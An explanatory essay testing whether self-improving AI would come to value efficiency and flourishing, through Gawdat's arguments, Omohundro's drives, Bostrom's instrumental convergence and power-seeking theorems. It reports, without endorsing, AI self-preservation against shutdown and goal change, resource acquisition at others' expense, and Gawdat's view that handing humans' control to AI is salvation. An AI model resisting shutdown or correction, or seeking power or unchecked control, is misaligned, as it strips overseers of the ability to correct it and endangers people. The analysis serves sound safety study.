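# Do self-improving AI systems come to value efficiency and long-run flourishing?

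## What exactly is being claimed?

The convergence hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI systems come to value efficiency and long-run flourishing over narrow short-term aims. Many researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, think that what a machine much more capable than people would do depends on the goals it happens to have. Supporters of the hypothesis expect intelligence itself to produce good goals, or at least to weaken bad ones. They think a clever enough system would avoid waste, plan far ahead and leave room for other life.

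One popular version of the claim comes from Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's lab for experimental projects, who now writes about AI and happiness. He presented it on 4 August 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). His argument about what AI will want takes only a few minutes of the interview, and most of the attention went to other parts, such as his forecast that AI will destroy jobs (Fortune, 2025).

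The argument begins with entropy, the tendency of the physical world to run down into disorder. Spilled tea does not jump back into the mug, and an untended garden becomes a jungle. Gawdat says intelligence brings order to this chaos, and the more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in doing so, much as Bartlett would build a company for $200,000 rather than a million if he could. A superintelligent AI would therefore not want to destroy ecosystems or kill a million people, because doing so would waste "energy, explosives, money, power and people". Gawdat calls this the minimum energy principle, borrowing a phrase from physics.

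Two words in that argument, "order" and "waste", contain hidden assumptions. A jungle holds far more species than a garden, so if the jungle is the disorder that intelligence sets right, order is not the same as the flourishing of living things. Using explosives is wasteful only if the explosion achieves nothing that whoever uses them wants. Calling the dead a waste of people assumes that people are worth keeping, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

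### Does Gawdat put it better elsewhere?

In Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, an interview with Geoff Nielson, Gawdat gives a fuller version of the claim. He imagines a general who orders an AI army to kill a million people. The AI asks why the general is being so stupid, since it can talk to the enemy's AI "in a microsecond" and settle the matter. Gawdat adds that efficient action avoids conflicts that escalate and consequences that lead to further conflicts.

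This is an improvement because it supplies a mechanism. War destroys things that both sides could have used, so two parties who can bargain quickly and trust the result should often prefer a deal. But this gives a strong party little reason to spare one that can neither resist nor offer anything.

In the same interview, Gawdat says that intelligence is "a force without polarity", neither good nor bad in itself, and a few minutes later that superior intelligence is altruistic by definition. The two statements are consistent only if the effect of intelligence follows a curve he describes in between. More intelligence does more good until people are clever enough to become politicians or corporate leaders but not clever enough to talk to their enemies. The effect then turns harmful, and becomes good again with still more intelligence. This picture is coherent, but the last part is a conjecture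 because no one has data on that level of intelligence, and a definition is not evidence. If "intelligent" includes "caring", a system that could outplan every government on Earth and cared about nobody would be just as dangerous, even though it would not count as intelligent.

Gawdat told Nielson that the argument has its own section, on "trusting intelligence", in *Alive* (2026), a book Gawdat was then writing with an AI character called Trixie. His emphasis has since stayed the same. He returned to The Diary Of A CEO in June 2026 for *Tech Whistleblower*, and the episode description identifies the greatest danger as the people in charge of AI, not the technology.

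Another argument for the same conclusion starts from human beings instead of entropy. An article on the website of the investment firm Walter Scott argues that most people disapprove of hurting others, that growing intelligence has taught people to value ecosystems and other species, and that a superintelligent being that continued this trend would share these values. The argument is probably better for leaving out the physics. But the article also compares AI to the infant Superman, whose powers serve good because of what his adoptive parents teach him, and this suggests that good values depend on upbringing and not on intelligence alone.

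*A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* makes a bolder claim. It is a reply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless developers change course, and it defends a "Superwisdom Thesis", on which repeated self-improvement *necessarily* produces wisdom along with ability. This thesis is hard to defend because a single possible exception would refute it. The version that is easiest to defend, and worth testing, is that most self-improving systems, starting from most of the goals developers are likely to give them, would tend towards thrift, patience and care.

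### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, gives the usual story, in which AI is at first inferior to people, then matches them, then exceeds them. Gawdat uses the word more loosely, so that if the cleverest human has an IQ of 200, an AI with an IQ of 250 counts. Both definitions are based on ability and leave motives open, because including motives would settle by definition the hypothesis about what these systems come to value.

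Self-improvement means that a system changes its own design, or builds its successor, to perform better. Gawdat introduces the idea by asking whom a company would hire to develop its next AI once the best engineer in the world is an AI. The example in the Bartlett interview is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which several AI agents look for performance problems in code, propose fixes and assess them. If each round of improvement made the next one faster, the result could be what Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, calls an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement rapidly leads to superintelligence. The hypothesis does not depend on such an explosion, because it could also hold or fail for systems that improve slowly.

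Some readers reasonably object to saying that a machine "wants" something. Tegmark calls behavior goal-oriented when it is "more easily explained via its effect than via its cause", a definition that assumes nothing about inner feelings. A chess program wants to win in this sense, because its moves are easier to predict from the fact that they lead to checkmate than from the state of its circuits.

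A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. The chess program's final goal is to win. Controlling the center of the board is an instrumental goal, so the program will give up the center if doing so wins the game.

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. For chess, the natural one gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. An agent rarely knows which outcome will follow from an action, so theorists usually have it compare actions by their expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is given that action.

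EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P is probability and U is the utility function. Suppose a sharp attacking move leads to a win 50% of the time, a draw 20% and a loss 30%. Its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. A quiet move that wins 35% of the time, draws 60% and loses 5% has an expected utility of 0.35 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.65, so the program plays the quiet move. If the utility function is changed so that a draw is worth nothing, the attack scores 0.5 and the quiet move 0.35, so the program attacks. The program's skill and its estimates of what will happen are the same in both cases, so its behavior changes only because its goal has changed.

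The convergence hypothesis is the claim that as a system gets better at everything on the probability side of that formula, the scores on the other side, U, will shift too, or at least that the system will act as though they had.

### Four steps

Getting from "intelligence avoids waste" to "a superintelligence would let other life flourish" takes four claims:

1. Self-improving systems use resources more efficiently.
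2. They therefore consume or destroy less.
3. They take a long view.
4. They care about the flourishing of others.

Accepting the efficiency claim doesn't commit anyone to the other claims, though people often mix them together in conversation and can feel committed to them all. A hypothetical chess-playing system shows this. Its only final goal is to win at chess, and it has enough general ability to rewrite its own code and to buy and run computers.

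Suppose a self-improving AI system becomes more efficient by rewriting its search so that examining each position uses half the electricity. Examining more positions still improves its chances a little, and its utility function doesn't include electricity use, so it now examines three times as many. Its electricity use rises by half, so the claim about consuming less is false of this system even though the efficiency claim is true.

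With a different utility function, one that subtracts a penalty for every unit of electricity used, the chess system may become very frugal. If that function also counts only the current game, the system will never study openings. An hour of study would make it stronger for years, but studying would use electricity now, and later wins are worth nothing to it. The system would then be frugal without valuing the long run.

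A system's horizon is how far ahead outcomes carry any noticeable weight. If a game-playing system counts every win over the next thousand years, it will look prudent, because it will maintain its hardware, store spare parts and protect its power supply. People will matter to it as opponents and for repairs. Once it has programs to play against and robots to do the repairs, people will stop mattering to it, though it will plan as carefully as ever. Tegmark makes a related point about an engineer in charge of a green hydroelectric project, who bears no malice towards ants but won't cancel the dam to save an anthill. The ants drown even though the project is efficient and far-sighted.

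These cases show gaps in the reasoning, but they don't show how often it would fail for real systems, and a tendency can hold despite a few exceptions. Splitting any argument into steps like this also biases readers against it. If each of the four claims has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. That makes the hypothesis look weak even though each claim is probably true given the earlier ones. The last claim might also be true for reasons unconnected with the first three, even if Gawdat's argument fails. Developers might succeed in building care for others into their systems, or moral reflection might lead the systems to it directly.

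A defender can reply more directly that nothing so devoted to chess deserves to be called superintelligent. Gawdat says something close to this. The example in the Bartlett interview is of people telling an AI to reduce humanity from seven billion to one. Gawdat thinks the AI will eventually conclude that this is "the wrong objective", as any smart person would.

A system can't find its objective wrong by the standard of its own utility function, because that function defines the objective. It would need a further standard, which could be another goal that conflicts with the objective, a concern for what its makers really meant, or moral truths that any sufficiently good reasoner would discover and act on. Each of these is possible, and serious philosophers have defended the last, but none follows from a dislike of waste. So Gawdat's remark about the wrong objective, which he makes almost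 in passing, supports the conclusion far more than the minimum energy principle does.

### Two ways to value efficiency

The phrase "comes to value efficiency" can mean that a system wants efficiency as a means to other goals or for its own sake, and the two lead to different behavior.

Nearly all the plausible arguments concern efficiency as a means to some other goal. One example is Stephen Omohundro's "efficiency drive", the tendency of goal-seeking systems to get more out of the resources they have. Gawdat's own business example is another. Gawdat says Bartlett would build the company for $200,000 if possible, but would have to pay ten million if forced to. The company is the goal and thrift is a means, since money saved on the company can be spent on something else. A system that values efficiency only as a means will waste resources when waste serves its goal better than thrift.

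A system that valued efficiency for its own sake would not clearly be better, and it is hard even to say what such a system would want. Efficiency is the amount of what an agent wants that it gets from each unit of resource, so a system that wanted only efficiency would have nothing to be efficient at. If it also wanted to win at chess, and maximized wins per unit of electricity, it should find the weakest opponent in the world, beat it once using as little electricity as possible, and then stop, because any harder game would lower the average. If its final goal were instead to use as little energy as possible, it would have a reason to switch itself off, which is harmless, but it would have the same reason to stop everything else that uses energy, including living things.

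The reading that is easy to believe gives other life no protection, and the reading that makes efficiency a real commitment could lead the system to harm it. A utility function that gives weight to other life would protect it. Efficiency would then be welcome, because the system would do more good with the resources it has.

### What hangs on it

If the hypothesis is true, less depends on the goals that developers give their systems. Even if a company specified those goals badly, or a government specified them maliciously, the systems would eventually correct them as they became more intelligent. Gawdat concludes that the dangerous period is when very intelligent machines report to "stupid leaders". He calls the moment when people hand over control completely "our salvation", and in the Info-Tech Research Group interview he puts it five to seven years away, or twelve at most. On this view,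 efforts to keep people in charge prolong the danger.

If the hypothesis is false, the same handover could be a catastrophic and irreversible mistake. It may be even worse if the hypothesis is half true. Suppose self-improvement reliably makes systems efficient and patient but doesn't make them care about flourishing. A system with a bad goal would then waste less, wait longer for its chance, and be more likely to succeed than a wasteful, impulsive system with the same goal.

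Gawdat says that anyone claiming to know the future is arrogant, and he does not act as though AI will develop good goals without human help. In the Bartlett interview, he describes Emma.Love, a start-up he co-founded to help people find and keep loving relationships, partly to show AI systems what human beings care about before those systems take charge. He also urges listeners to "magnify ethics" so that AI learns what being human is like. These lessons may only be meant to inform an AI that already has good goals. But if they are also meant to shape what the AI cares about, then its goals depend on what people teach it.

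## Why would a self-improving system become more efficient?

The first of the four claims, that self-improving systems use resources more efficiently, has the best argument. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving AI, developed it between 2007 and 2013. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, from a September 2007 conference in San Francisco, contains an early version.

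### Omohundro's argument

Everything a system does, from moving earth to proving theorems, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Having more of these resources helps with almost any goal. Omohundro calls something a "vulnerability" if it uses up resources without serving the system's own goals.

For example, a man might prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Each trip looks worthwhile to him, but after three trips he is back where he started, with less fuel and less time. No utility function fits these preferences, because Berkeley would need a higher score than San Francisco, San Francisco a higher score than Palo Alto, and Palo Alto a higher score than Berkeley.

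Beliefs can be vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a system thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price takes in $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. Omohundro calls such offers Dutch bets.

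Animals have flaws like these too. Omohundro recalls a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution would remove this flaw only if shiny bumpers were common enough for birds that ignored them to leave more offspring. A system that understands its own design can work out which situations would trigger its flaws, including some it has never met, and change itself beforehand.

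Omohundro then adapts a theorem from the mathematician John von Neumann and others, according to which a system with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer. The original versions started from axioms that any rational agent should accept. An AI with a complicated history might not obey these axioms, so Omohundro argues instead that a system suffers a loss whenever it breaks them. Self-improving systems of very different designs would then move towards the same way of making decisions, because each has a reason to avoid these losses.

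In Omohundro's account, a wealth-seeking agent and an altruistic one would both look for ways to get more from their resources, but their goals would not converge. The wealth-seeking agent would turn its resources into money, and the altruistic one would spend them on trying to create world peace.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) derives three other drives alongside the efficiency drive. The self-preservation drive leads a system to stop people from shutting it down or altering its goals, since a system that no longer runs can't achieve anything. The acquisition drive leads it to gather more resources, and the creativity drive leads it to look for new ways of reaching its goals. Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer could in principle build a system that lacks one of them.

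The arguments for an efficiency drive and an acquisition drive share the premise that more resources help. The same reasoning therefore predicts both thrift and hoarding. Omohundro himself feared that efficiency, self-preservation and acquisition together could produce an AI that acts like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath".

### How much of this holds up?

A system can have a good reason to avoid waste without having a reason to maximize expected utility. The man in Palo Alto could stop wasting fuel without changing any of his preferences if he followed a rule against driving back to a city he had already left. He would go to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, and stay there, but no utility function would describe his preferences. Later researchers have built formal models to find out which tendencies follow from having goals, but the argument for efficiency needs only a reason to avoid waste.

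The resources needed to search for flaws are a bigger problem. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro said that self-improving systems "will proactively consider all possibilities", which no finite system can do. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro makes the more careful claim that a sufficiently powerful system should come close to the best behavior possible for its level of resources. On this account, an efficiency improvement takes resources once to make and then saves them for as long as the system runs, so the sooner the system makes it, the better.

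That is true of improvements worth making. A system that expects to run for a week has little reason to spend three days speeding itself up by 10%. How soon an improvement has to save more resources than it used depends on how long the system expects to run.

Developers of today's tools don't always check whether an improvement saves more resources than it took to make. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) discusses EffiLearner, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own code using measurements of how the code runs. The method reduced running time and memory use across 22 models. But its evaluation left out the energy the models used for the rewriting, so it doesn't show how many times a program would have to run to save more energy than that. A program that runs only once probably wouldn't save enough.

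### The resource balance principle

Omohundro's resource balance principle describes how a system can allocate its resources better. At the best allocation, a little more of a resource would add the same amount of expected utility wherever the system put it. For example, if a slightly larger heart would help a body more than slightly larger lungs, the body should have a larger heart and smaller lungs.

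Suppose a system has 100 units of chip area to divide between memory, *x*, and processing, *y*, and that its utility is

U = 10√x + 20√y, where x + y = 100

The square roots mean that each extra unit helps less than the one before. With an even split, U is 212.1. One more unit of memory would then add about 5/√50, or 0.71, and one more unit of processing would add about 10/√50, or 1.41. Moving a unit from memory to processing therefore gains about 0.7. The system should keep moving units until the two figures are equal:

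5/√x = 10/√y, so y = 4x, so x = 20 and y = 80

Utility is now 223.6, about 5% higher, and an extra unit on either side would add 1.12. Shifting more units to processing would lower utility, and giving it all 100 would yield only 200. A system that kept the even split would need 111 units to match what the balanced system achieves with 100.

The principle depends on diminishing returns. If each extra unit helped more than the last, the point where the two figures are equal could be the worst allocation instead of the best. Real systems also have no formula for U, so they have to estimate what another unit of anything would add.

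Omohundro applies the principle widely. A system should keep a detailed memory of a meeting with a tiger, compress memories that matter less, and forget experiences that will never be useful again. It might store data in compressed form in its main memory and unpack the data only in its small, fast cache. Omohundro thinks a human programmer would find this too complicated to bother with. If the system could redesign its hardware, it would have reasons to build with atomic precision and to use reversible computing, which in principle can avoid giving off heat.

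### What AI already does for AI

AI systems now make other AI systems more efficient, and the best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, the Google system that Gawdat uses as an example. AlphaEvolve proposes programs, scores them with an automatic evaluator, and uses the better ones to generate the next round.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system discovered a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had been using the rule for over a year by then. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation, by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, and local improvements often have small overall effects for this reason. But AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so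 it slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported broader results, including a circuit design that went into Google's next generation of AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its cache, a job that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, a Google database, it reduced the data written to storage for each request by 20%. Other companies have similar tools. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that an AI system that writes kernels at Meta made production workloads run 1.5 to 2 times as fast and shortened development from weeks to hours.

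These savings are real but weak evidence for an efficiency *drive*, because people asked for them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies AlphaEvolve's evaluator, and Google Cloud, which offers the system to businesses, tells customers to begin by setting up a scoring function. If a customer's function gave the highest score to the slowest correct program, the same loop would find slow programs. AlphaEvolve shows that AI can find savings that experts missed, but not that an AI would look for them on its own.

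### A case closer to the drive

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It measures how well AI models choose experiments in AI research, using eight tasks such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposes an experiment, and a second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment on a single H100 chip and reports back. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

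The result is expressed as a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much chip time as the expert to reach the same score. GPT-4, from 2023, has a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Final scores, regardless of the chip time used, have doubled every 14.6 months, without any such acceleration.

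The model's instructions are to get the highest score it can. Chip time is limited, so using it well is a means to a better score, which is how Omohundro argued efficiency should arise. People still chose the limit, but nobody had to define efficiency or reward it separately.

The model's own thinking, however, doesn't count towards the 40 hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. The total cost of a run rose by 53%, so whether the model became more efficient depends on whether chip time or money is scarce. A superintelligence would also have reason to economize only on what was scarce for it.

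There are reasons to be cautious about the multiplier. The tasks have fast, clean scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between runs and ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An AI-based check of the literature found no newly invented component in 540 submissions from the models. They mostly tuned and combined known methods, and the savings from doing so could run out.

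### What happens when nobody asks?

Code that a model writes without any instruction about speed is a better test of unprompted efficiency. *Green Code or Costly Code?* cites a benchmark of 42 models in which programs by the best open-source model, StarCoder2-15B, took 2.59 times as long to run as human solutions and used 1.71 times as much memory at their peak. This evidence is older, and newer models may well do better. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes work in which certain changes to the prompt reduced the energy that generated code used, which suggests that the models were already able to write more efficient code.

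Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer, are a clearer case. The length of that working, in tokens (short pieces of text), largely determines how much computation an answer takes. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models very easy questions, such as how many centimeters long a one-meter steel rod is. OpenAI's o3 used 235 tokens of thinking on average, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 used 706, and Magistral Small, an open model, used 3,303. Sonnet 4 answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with thinking and 97.4% without it.

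Models also think longer than they need to on harder questions, even though those questions justify more thinking. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut off chains of reasoning at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each, and found the earliest point at which accuracy peaked. Across six open models and four groups of tests in mathematics, science and programming, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy had dropped by 9 percentage points by the end of the reasoning. Some of the drop is probably an artifact, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead measures when a model settles on its final answer, and finds that 41–52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after that point.

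Wasting more tokens doesn't always mean losing more accuracy. On a standard set of mathematics problems, Guan and colleagues found that 79% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On graduate-level science questions, 61% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

The training reward explains the surplus. As Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, standard training rewards a correct answer equally whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. The developer pays for the electricity, but the model's reward doesn't include that cost. The extra tokens on the steel rod are therefore hardly a vulnerability by Omohundro's definition, because they don't lower the model's reward.

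A supporter of Omohundro could fairly say that these studies don't count against his argument, since the models can't redesign themselves. The drop in accuracy on science questions is a loss even by the standard used in training, and a model that could edit itself would have a reason to fix it. For now, reasoning models are like the bird, because training removes only the flaws that come up during training and lower the score.

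The studies do count against the looser idea that AI systems automatically become thriftier as they become more capable. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading AI agents could predict how much of their budget the rest of a task would take, and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) cites findings that agents' token use varies widely between runs of the same task and that models systematically underestimate how much they will use. A system that underestimates its token use can't apply the resource balance principle very well. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes research finding that models often exceed tight token limits in their prompts, so telling a model its budget only partly solves the problem.

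### Training models to think less

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test of this on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.005 per token. On grade-school math problems, average length fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, but accuracy also fell, from 53.9% to 35.6%.

The average reward per answer rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 at the start to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 by the end. The model had become more efficient at what the reward measured, even though it had become much worse at mathematics.

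Lee and colleagues found a subtler way for such training to fail. A common method generates a group of answers to each question, 16 in their experiments, and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the rest of its group. If wrong answers also lose reward for length, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long wrong one. When all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and the model learns to stop early. Even a penalty one-thirtieth the size of the bonus for short correct answers caused this. Over 1,200 training steps, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 901.

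When Lee and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, one run worked and another collapsed. They therefore added a control that reduces the pressure to be brief whenever accuracy drops. With this control, their model used 62% fewer tokens on a standard mathematics test and was about as accurate as before.

Other methods are designed to cut only the less useful reasoning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalizes the steps that contribute least to reaching the correct answer, and reports that this shortened reasoning by 56.3% on average and raised accuracy by 4.3%. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) shows why cutting all reasoning equally would be a mistake. One model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 41.4% with 2,000 tokens to 55.6% with 10,000, then fell to 53.1% with 16,000.

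In experiments with the Qwen3 models, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that reasoning length matters mainly on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. Its training method estimates whether longer or shorter reasoning would currently help on each question, and adjusts the reward to match. This is close to the resource balance principle, though here the researchers' reward sets the balance.

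## How strong is the argument that different goals lead to the same means?

Omohundro expected a wealth-seeking agent and an altruistic one to economize for the same reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

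- Self-preservation, which is also one of Omohundro's drives.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection, which at its simplest means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into valued outputs.
- Resource acquisition, which corresponds to Omohundro's acquisition drive.

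The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, compares agents to drivers in *Instrumental Convergence*. Drivers have many destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel. The comparison also applies to efficiency, since a car that burns less fuel goes further on the same tank wherever it is heading.

Efficiency comes under technological perfection, a goal that Bostrom qualifies carefully. An agent has to weigh the benefits of a better technology against the effort and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it. Whether the technology is worth adopting also depends on whose goals it serves. Mechanized looms made more cloth from the same inputs, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good reasons, because the looms made their skills worthless. Even a superintelligence without rivals might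 decline a technology that it had no use for or that threatened its own stability. Intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses either. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

So the thesis describes a tendency with exceptions. Several researchers have tried to find out how strong the tendency is by proving theorems about simple agents.

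### Taking what is useful

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe divided into separate regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the scores it gives to each region's final state. At every step, it chooses what to do in each region and which of its resources to use there. Some actions need resources and some produce them.

An agent can have reason to take resources from a region where people live even if it is indifferent to that region, meaning that it gives every state of the region the same score. Suppose the agent can do something there that yields at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. If the resources gained would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. Extra resources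 never hurt, because the agent can leave them unused, and they help if the best available strategy needs them.

By a further theorem, an agent that does care about the region still extracts resources from it if the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference between the region's best and worst scores. If the agent cares only a little about the people there, that difference is small, so a small gain elsewhere can be enough.

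Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. Changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns every cell, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to.

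Their universe has no more efficient way of changing a cell, but it is easy to add one. Suppose an agent has six units of energy, no more cells to burn, and ten 0s that it would like to turn into 1s. At one unit each, it can change six. A technique that halves the energy needed per cell would let it change all ten and have a unit left over. An agent that preferred 0s, faced with ten 1s, would gain just as much. But the technique only helps agents that want more than six cells changed. An agent that wanted only six changed would end up with spare energy it had no use for.

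The agents in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems know everything about their universe, plan perfectly and are not part of the world they act on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the theorems may reveal little about which strategies a limited system would find.

### Counting goals

A different approach is to ask how many possible goals an action would serve. For example, an agent might have to choose between going left, which leads to outcome A, and going right, which lets it choose between B and C. If the reward for each outcome is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best outcome lies on the right two times in three. With nine outcomes on the right, it would lie there nine times in ten.

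The same result follows without probabilities. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes. A gets the reward of 3 in two of them, so going right is best in the other four.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalize this kind of counting. They study Markov decision processes, which have states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. For any assignment of rewards, they consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose going left and going right lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent can't reach any other way, and the right part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the left part. Then going right is optimal under at least as many shuffles as going left.

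They also define the power that a state *s* gives an agent:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total discounted reward an optimal agent could collect starting from *s*. R(s) is the reward for being in *s* already, which the formula subtracts because the agent had no control over it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of ½. A state where it can stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of ⅔, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

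Shutdown is a state that an agent can never leave, so agents that maximize average reward over the long run tend to avoid it. In the small environment that Turner and colleagues use as their main example, they prove that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the ways to shuffle rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters, because shutdown is one of four states in that environment where the agent can stay forever.

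The theorems apply to optimal behavior in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the most worrying step, from keeping options open to accumulating resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture. A route with high power can also be worse than another route for most goals, because power is an average over goals and a few goals for which the route is enormously valuable can raise that average.

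In the choice between left and right, an agent that wants A loses by going right, and the theorem shows only that such agents are in the minority. A more efficient method is different, because any agent can use it to get the same result and keep whatever it saved. It is like a right-hand branch that leads to A, B and C, which no agent would lose by taking.

### What if the goals are really random?

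Bostrom combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent agent could have more or less any final goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow takes this claim literally. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and independently draws a random number for how much Sia likes each complete way the world could go.

Sia is then equally likely to prefer either option when she has two, but when she has three or more, some are more likely than others to be her favorite. Gallow finds three such biases. Sia tends to favor options that leave less to chance, because a gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, and averages are less extreme. She tends to favor options that allow more choices later. In many decisions she also tends to keep her present desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*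 denies that rationality requires this.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology or resources. An option that leads to more choices later isn't necessarily safe. If survivors of Russian roulette get to make further decisions, and the safe option ends the game, Sia will often play. The biases he does find may also be small. People who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to choose either.

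The convergence thesis is about first steps, so a defender can reply that comparing complete plans two at a time is the wrong test. Suppose Sia has ten plans, each with a different certain outcome. Two start work immediately and eight begin by building a better tool. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but the best of the ten has an 80% chance of beginning with building the tool.

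In an online discussion of an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow agreed that plans of this kind are more numerous, but said they are also less predictable. Gallow thought it hard to say which effect would be larger, and the example supports this. Suppose Sia's liking for each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve. If each tool-building plan has two equally likely outcomes of its own, the probability that Sia builds the tool falls from 80% to about 69%. If each has nine, the probability falls to about 47%.

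The weakest part of Gallow's case is that it assigns Sia's desires at random. How she feels about a world with a billion paperclips gives no indication of how she feels about the same world with one more. By contrast, an agent with a recognizable desire for paperclips ranks worlds largely by how many they contain, so a machine that makes paperclips more cheaply helps it reach a world it ranks higher. Gallow responds to objections about the random draw by asking what distribution the objector would use instead. This is a fair request, and answering it means considering the goals that developers are likely to produce rather than "most possible goals".

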